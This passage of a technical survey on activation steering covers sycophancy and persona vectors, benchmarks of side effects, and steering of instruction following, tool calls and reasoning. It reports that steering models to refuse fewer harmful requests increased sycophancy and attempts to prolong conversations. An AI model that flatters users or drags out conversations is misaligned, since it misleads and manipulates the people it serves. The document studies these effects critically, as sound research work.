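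The random direction is an important control because an edit can lower the score without affecting sycophancy. A model damaged by the edit might repeat its earlier answer or fail to process the objection, and the test would count either response as standing firm. Lowering the rate to 43% with a sycophancy vector would therefore not have shown an effect specific to that vector. The fall to 0% and the rise to 90% are much better evidence. Testing several random directions would be better, since their effects can differ widely, as they did in Sokoban. Panickssery and colleagues had no such control, so their small changes in sycophancy and MMLU scores could partly come from disturbing the model in any direction.

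A plausible reason for the ranking of the three vectors is that whether a letter-only reply means giving in depends on the earlier answer, while a spoken reply has several words that express the model's position. Another is that comparing two versions of the model can pick up anything else that changed during training, such as writing style.

It is less clear that the best vector represents a general willingness to give in. Fel and colleagues had a language model describe the tokens that most strongly activated each vector, and most descriptions concerned formatting or text boundaries. Descriptions related to agreement appeared only for the spoken vector, in its first eight layers, where it responded to the opening words of its own training replies. The vector might therefore control sycophancy partly by making replies more likely to open with an apology or a disagreement. The test also used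 the same kind of challenged question as the pairs, so it does not show whether the vector would reduce flattery about a user's poem or political views.

### Sycophancy as an outcome contrast

Fel and colleagues also used a sycophancy direction to influence preference training. A language model flagged fewer than 1% of the training examples as sycophantic, yet ordinary training on this data made the trained model more sycophantic. In models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, penalising reliance on the direction kept sycophancy near its earlier level and preserved the benchmark gains.

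According to the technical details for one of these runs, the direction came from an outcome contrast. Using 4,706 conversations in which the model had first answered correctly, the team subtracted the average activations for the 2,489 replies in which it stood firm from the average for the 2,217 in which it gave in. This approach had failed in the gridworld because the activations at the fork were identical. Here the activations came from the reply, after the model had begun to give in or stand firm, so the two groups could differ.

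On new questions, the direction ranked a reply that gave in above one that stood firm 98.1% of the time, using only the words before the answer letter. This fell to 93.1% after training with the penalty, but a newly trained probe still separated the replies perfectly. As with the backgrounds behind the birds, training had moved some of the information away from the original direction.

### Persona vectors and entire answers

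Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) developed persona vectors, which use whole answers to represent character traits. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses their method for sycophancy and hallucination and describes the main steps. The model answers questions under system prompts that encourage or discourage a trait. The researcher filters the answers, then subtracts the average activations of those without the trait from the average activations of those with it, which gives one vector per layer.

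*Steering at the Source* (2026) gives examples of such prompts. For the trait "evil", one prompt asks for malice and the other for answers that are "ethical, helpful, and focused on human wellbeing". The resulting vector runs from emphatic kindness, rather than ordinary behaviour, to malice. Subtracting it could therefore make a model more moralising as well as less malicious. Full answers contain much more of the behaviour than a single answer letter does, but they can also differ in length, tone and subject, and filtering for the trait does not remove these differences.

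Traits may also overlap. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf persona vectors, which were made for other purposes, rival steering aimed specifically at sycophancy. A vector made for sycophancy may well change other behaviours too.

Persona vectors can also be useful during training. In preventative steering, the researcher adds the vector for an unwanted trait while the model trains, so that training pushes the weights less in that direction, and removes the vector afterwards. When Fel and colleagues tried this with their sycophancy direction, it gave a better balance between sycophancy and capability than filtering the data or lowering the learning rate, but did less well than their best penalty.

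### Side effects on other behaviours

A test of general knowledge would not show that a vector had made a model less biased but more sycophantic. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) looked for such trade-offs in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark originally called SteeringControl. They steered the models to refuse fewer harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias, then measured behaviours they had not targeted, including sycophancy.

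For a test with score y before steering and y′ afterwards, effectiveness is the average of

(y′ − y) / (1 − y)

over the target tests. Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.92 counts as 20%, because it closes a fifth of the remaining gap. Side effects, which the benchmark calls entanglement, are the square root of the average (y′ − y)² over all other tests. Squaring prevents improvements and losses from cancelling, so the figure measures how much changed and not how much got worse.

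The benchmark compares five methods. DIM and ACE both remove a mean difference from the activations, but ACE shifts them to a typical value instead of zero. Contrastive activation addition builds a vector from letter pairs and adds it at one layer. PCA uses the main direction of variation in the activations, and LAT uses the main direction in the differences between activations. The table gives effectiveness divided by entanglement for Llama, so higher is better. A negative value means the target behaviour moved the wrong way.

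| Method | Fewer refusals | Less hallucination | Less bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 7.91 | 0.33 | 4.19 |
| DIM | 6.70 | 0.30 | 5.61 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.90 | 0.79 | 4.26 |
| PCA | 0.54 | 1.76 | 2.13 |
| LAT | −0.29 | 0.20 | 1.42 |

The gap between letter pairs and the first two methods on refusal is large, but the letter pairs may not be the cause, because the methods also differ in whether they add or remove a direction and in which tokens they edit. The high ratios for bias also need careful interpretation, because a small improvement can have a high ratio if its side effects are very small. No method closed as much as 20% of the gap to a perfect bias score.

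Reasoning was the most stable ability, with average entanglement below 2% whatever the target. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy, favouring certain brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations, were the most vulnerable, deteriorating by 76% in the worst case. Suppressing refusal consistently increased sycophancy and attempts to keep the user talking. It also lowered scores on everyday moral judgements by up to 26%, though the effect was severe in Llama and negligible in Qwen.

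Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right, with largest shifts of 28% and 25%. This makes a side effect measured in one model a poor guide to side effects in another. None of the five methods steers with a random direction, so it is unclear how much of the change is specific to the vectors. The entanglement measure uses squared values, so random variation between test runs also increases it.

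Siu and colleagues normally rejected any combination of layer and coefficient that changed the model's next-token predictions too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination was more effective, but the side effects often more than doubled.

Conditional steering can also limit side effects by applying the edit only when the cosine similarity between the prompt's activations and a reference vector exceeds a threshold. For refusal, it was as effective as steering without the filter, and its side effects were close to those of filtered steering. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective setting and added only minor side effects. It worked poorly for bias because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold, and the edit was often applied when it should not have been.

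Even a well-chosen condition controls only when the vector is active, so the vector can still change behaviours it wasn't meant to change. When Siu and colleagues used conditional steering to stop Llama from contradicting the text it was given, the model also became more willing to answer harmful requests, much more biased and worse at moral judgements.

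## Steering under realistic instructions, tools and reasoning problems

Steering is of little practical use if the model then fails at the user's task, so RealControlBench measures both the intended change and task success. Cai and colleagues tested mean differences, probe directions, PCA and LAT (as in SteeringSafety), and shifts to 48 attention heads with accurate probes. They used Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and also tested single autoencoder features on Gemma.

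### The same question with and without an instruction

The team computed each instruction vector from 100 questions with and without the instruction, using the activations at the last token before the answer. They then steered the models on 200 new questions. An answer counted as a success only if it passed an automatic format check and Qwen3-8B judged it coherent and adequate.

The first percentage in each cell is for the mean difference and the second is for the probe. The last row shows the result of putting the instruction in the prompt.

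| Required format | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lowercase | 85.0 / 89.5 | 80.5 / 79.5 | 89.0 / 88.0 |
| One sentence | 67.0 / 71.0 | 28.0 / 24.5 | 13.0 / 10.5 |
| No commas | 29.0 / 21.0 | 20.0 / 33.0 | 59.0 / 50.0 |
| Ends with a question | 9.0 / 15.0 | 3.5 / 3.0 | 6.0 / 3.0 |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Average | 38.0 / 39.3 | 26.4 / 28.0 | 33.4 / 30.3 |
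| Average with prompting | 95.6 | 90.9 | 89.9 |

Prompting performs far better than steering, and the true gap is probably larger because the steering results are inflated. For each format, the team tried 15 combinations of layer and strength and reported the best score on the same 200 questions. Even so, neither method matched Qwen's 16% rate of question endings without steering.

No internal method produced the fixed closing sentence, probably because a prompt keeps the exact words available for the model to look up when it reaches the end of its answer. The vector comes from a single position before the answer starts, and it would have to supply both the words and the moment to use them. Cai and colleagues argue in their theoretical analysis that a prompt also changes what the model can read from earlier tokens, which an edit at one position may be unable to reproduce. Lowercase is easier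 because the same edit helps at every token.

### What the near tie means

The mean difference steered better than the probe in the earlier comparisons on truthfulness, AxBench concepts and output languages. Here, the probe has the higher average on two of the three models. The mean difference did better in eight of the twelve comparisons in which either method succeeded, but with 200 questions, most of the gaps could be due to chance. The clearest gap is for avoiding commas on Llama, where the probe did better.

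Fairer tuning may be part of the explanation. Both methods had the same 15 settings, and the team measured edit strength relative to activation length. In the output-language study, by contrast, the probe's edit may have been too weak. But unequal tuning cannot explain every earlier result. Sadeghi and Becker compared edits with equal side effects and still found a large advantage for the mean difference on truthfulness.

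The two directions may also be very similar in this benchmark. A probe differs from the mean difference because it uses the covariance of the activations, but 200 training examples are too few to estimate the covariance well, so a regularised probe might stay close to the mean difference. The PCA and LAT averages are also within four points of the other two on every model, which is consistent with all four methods finding much the same direction. Cosine similarities between the directions would test this.

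The near tie therefore counts against a general rule that mean differences steer better than probes, but it does not overturn the results on other tasks. Nor does it show that probe accuracy is a good guide to steering. Shifting the selected attention heads left Qwen's average at 3.2%, the same as without steering. For each instruction, between 643 and 745 of its 1,152 heads classified all 40 validation examples correctly, so accuracy could not determine which 48 to choose. Only one prompt in each pair contains the instruction, and many heads can detect the instruction without helping the model follow it.

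In another of the benchmark's tests, models judged whether a command proposed by an agent was safe. The mean difference raised accuracy by 4 to 9 percentage points and the probe by at most 0.2, but the team scaled the two vectors differently, so the probe's edit may have been too small. The best result with any method was 51%, well below the 65% to 86% that always answering "safe" would have scored, depending on the model's test set.

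The benchmark contains no fully hand-designed edit. The closest is the autoencoder feature on Gemma, which the team chose by how strongly its activation separated the two groups. It produced lowercase answers 84.5% of the time but avoided commas only 5% of the time, and it averaged 19.2%. This result is weak evidence of how well an edit would work if a person designed it after studying the network.

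### Deciding when to use a tool

An agent with tools has to decide whether to call one, ask for missing information or explain that no suitable tool is available. Cai and colleagues made 2,700 pairs for each decision. Both members of a pair contain the same request and list of tools, but one ends with a reply that makes the desired decision and the other with a reply that does something else. They took the activations at the end of the complete reply.

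They then steered each test request towards the decision that was correct for it. The test therefore measures whether a vector can produce a given decision, not whether it improves the model's judgement. The mean difference raised correct decisions from 32.0% to 41.3% on Qwen and from 38.7% to 44.3% on Gemma, but had almost no effect on Llama. The autoencoder feature reached 46.3% on Gemma, the best result for an internal method, but prompting reached 65.7%.

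A correct first decision did not always lead to a completed task. On Qwen, steering with the mean difference produced slightly more correct decisions than prompting, but after the user supplied the missing information or tool, it succeeded in only 18.3% of cases, compared with 24.5% for prompting. The vector stayed active during this second turn, so a vector for asking questions may have kept suppressing the tool call that was now needed. In longer conversations, the best internal method beat prompting on all three models, but its success rate was only 10.5% on Qwen, 7.0% on Llama and 1.2% on Gemma.

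Steering works much better when the only aim is to start or prevent a tool call. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) made pairs of coding requests that differ in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss". They kept the pairs in which the verb changed whether Qwen3-8B called a tool, and averaged the activation differences over 300 of them to get a steering vector. On 200 new pairs, adding the vector at the last prompt token always started a tool call, and subtracting it always prevented one.

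After rescaling, the same vector fully controlled whether the model called web search, database and email tools, while a random vector of the same length changed no decisions. In long customer-support conversations with 16 to 43 tools, it started calls on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text and prevented 36.7% of the calls the model would have made. These tests check only the first token of the reply, not whether the model chose the right tool or used it correctly. This difference in measurement explains part of the gap between these results and those on RealControlBench. The pairs may explain more, because Gong and colleagues took activations at the point of decision, while Cai and colleagues took them after the reply was complete.

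Gong and colleagues also selected five autoencoder-like features that seemed to suppress tool calls and set their contributions to zero. This raised the call rate on "discuss"-type requests to 25.5%, compared with 100% for the mean difference. The edit tested how the model decides whether to call a tool and changed only five of 655,360 features, so 25.5% may not be the most that editing selected features can achieve.

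Steering a model's tool calls does not require matched pairs. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, ranked ordinary questions by how likely the model was to begin a tool call, then subtracted the average activations for low-ranked questions from those for high-ranked ones. On Qwen3-4B, a coefficient of 2 raised the call rate from 7% to 82%, and the model still nearly always chose the appropriate tool. With live web search, stronger steering raised accuracy on questions about obscure subjects from 29% to 56%, with about 1.1 searches per question. At a coefficient of 3, the model began to produce malformed calls.

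Chen and colleagues also clamped the activations' component along this direction. The highest clamp produced calls on only 16% of questions in Qwen3-4B, but on every question in a Gemma model. They suggest that clamping erases useful differences between questions. But the edits may also have differed in size, because the highest clamp was three standard deviations above the normal average, while the addition moved every activation by twice the gap between the two groups.

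A whole task is harder to capture in one vector than a single decision. *Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested steering on household, shopping, science and navigation tasks. On Qwen3-8B, a fixed contrastive activation addition vector lowered the average score from 30.6 to 22.8, while vectors built from successes and failures on similar past tasks raised it to 36.3. A second fixed mean-difference method scored 31.9, so using one vector for everything does not always lower the score.

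### More accurate and shorter reasoning

For mathematical reasoning, Cai and colleagues paired a correct solution by GPT-5.1 with the steered model's own solution to the same problem. The model's solution could also be correct, so the vector partly represents a difference in writing style. The team used 160 problems from MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, to make the vectors and 60 others to choose the settings. They then tested these settings on the remaining 280 and, without further tuning, on problems from two mathematics competitions, 40 from the AMC and 30 from the harder AIME.

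Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, AMC and AIME.

| Method | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 81.4 / 60.0 / 10.0 | 48.6 / 25.0 / 6.7 | 50.4 / 12.5 / 0 |
| Prompting | 79.3 / 57.5 / 20.0 | 52.1 / 22.5 / 6.7 | 47.9 / 7.5 / 0 |
| Mean difference | 83.9 / 60.0 / 10.0 | 46.1 / 30.0 / 10.0 | 50.4 / 12.5 / 0 |
| Probe | 84.3 / 60.0 / 16.7 | 51.8 / 27.5 / 3.3 | 51.1 / 12.5 / 0 |

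The probe is the best internal method on MATH500 for Qwen and Llama and ties with PCA on Gemma. It beats the mean difference by only one problem on Qwen and two on Gemma. On Llama it wins by 16 problems, but there the mean difference does better on both competitions. Gains on MATH500 therefore do not reliably carry over to the competitions, although the competition sets are too small to measure transfer well, since one AIME problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

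The pairs used to shorten reasoning are more closely matched. GPT-5.1 solved 64 problems in detail and then rewrote each solution more briefly, with the same method and the same correct answer. The next table gives the change in reasoning length and the accuracy on all 500 problems in MATH500.

| Method | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% / 80.6% | 0% / 50.6% | 0% / 48.4% |
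| Prompting | −41.5% / 77.0% | −29.6% / 47.2% | −38.4% / 43.8% |
| Mean difference | −3.2% / 81.8% | −19.3% / 30.6% | −1.0% / 48.4% |
| Probe | −1.6% / 81.2% | −22.8% / 33.8% | −2.3% / 48.4% |

On Llama, steering with the mean difference shortened the reasoning less than prompting did, but it reduced the number of correct answers out of 500 by 100, compared with 17 for prompting. It hardly changed the length of the other two models' reasoning. Llama's accuracy fell despite careful matching. The short solutions had to keep only 80% of the essential steps, so the vector may have caused Llama to skip some that it needed.

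Cai and colleagues' analysis gives a more general reason for such trade-offs. Let s_g be the gradient of the target behaviour with respect to the activations, and let s_u be the corresponding gradient for accuracy. A small edit leaves accuracy unchanged only if it is perpendicular to s_u. For an edit of length 1, the largest possible gain in the target is then

‖s_g‖ |sin θ|,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. At 90 degrees, protecting accuracy costs nothing, but at 30 degrees it halves the gain. Neither a mean difference nor a probe direction takes s_u into account.

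### A feature that starts step-by-step reasoning

Steering with a chosen feature worked better than steering with a mean difference at making a model reason at all. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) told models to answer directly, without explanation, then tried to restore step-by-step reasoning by steering only the first generation step. Using school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, they computed the mean difference between prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning and prompts that asked for a direct answer. They also listed the features that differed most between the two kinds of prompt, tested each one separately on training problems and kept those that helped.

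The second benchmark was a logical deduction task from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). Each cell gives the accuracy with no steering, with the mean difference, and with the chosen features.

| Model | GSM8K | BBH logical deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 / 68.4 / 73.3 | 50.8 / 56.0 / 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 / 34.6 / 60.0 | 83.2 / 83.6 / 88.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4 / 16.2 / 74.0 | 59.6 / 59.6 / 65.6 |

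The features transferred to BBH better than the mean difference did on all three models, by about five to six percentage points. Output length supports this result. On Llama, answers to the logic problems averaged 53 tokens with the feature but only 3 with the mean difference, the same as without steering. The mean difference had led Llama to write out its reasoning on arithmetic problems but not on logic problems.

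He and colleagues suggest that the mean difference mixes reasoning with the format, length and wording of the prompts, whereas a sparse feature isolates the reasoning signal. This is plausible because their prompts also differ in the role they give the model and the answer format they require. But the selection procedure favoured the features, because the team chose them by testing their effects on the model and adjusted only the strength of the mean difference. The edit also used a single feature only on Llama; it used five on Qwen and ten on Gemma. A fairer test would use more closely matched prompts and choose among several candidate directions in the same way.

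It is also uncertain whether such features represent reasoning itself. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, found that some texts without reasoning activated supposed reasoning features, while some paraphrases of reasoning did not. The study by He and colleagues tested the effect of wording alone with a prompt that asked for words like "First" and "Next" but no calculation. Llama's feature was less active on this prompt than on the one asking for a direct answer, so it does not respond only to those words.

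The feature's activation was unrelated to whether the answer was correct. The feature seems to start step-by-step reasoning without making it more accurate. When the prompt already asked for step-by-step reasoning, steering raised Llama's GSM8K accuracy only from 79.3% to 84.1%, and Qwen3-4B's from 61.1% to 62.5%. The gains on MATH500 may have been small partly because the models were already writing out their solutions.
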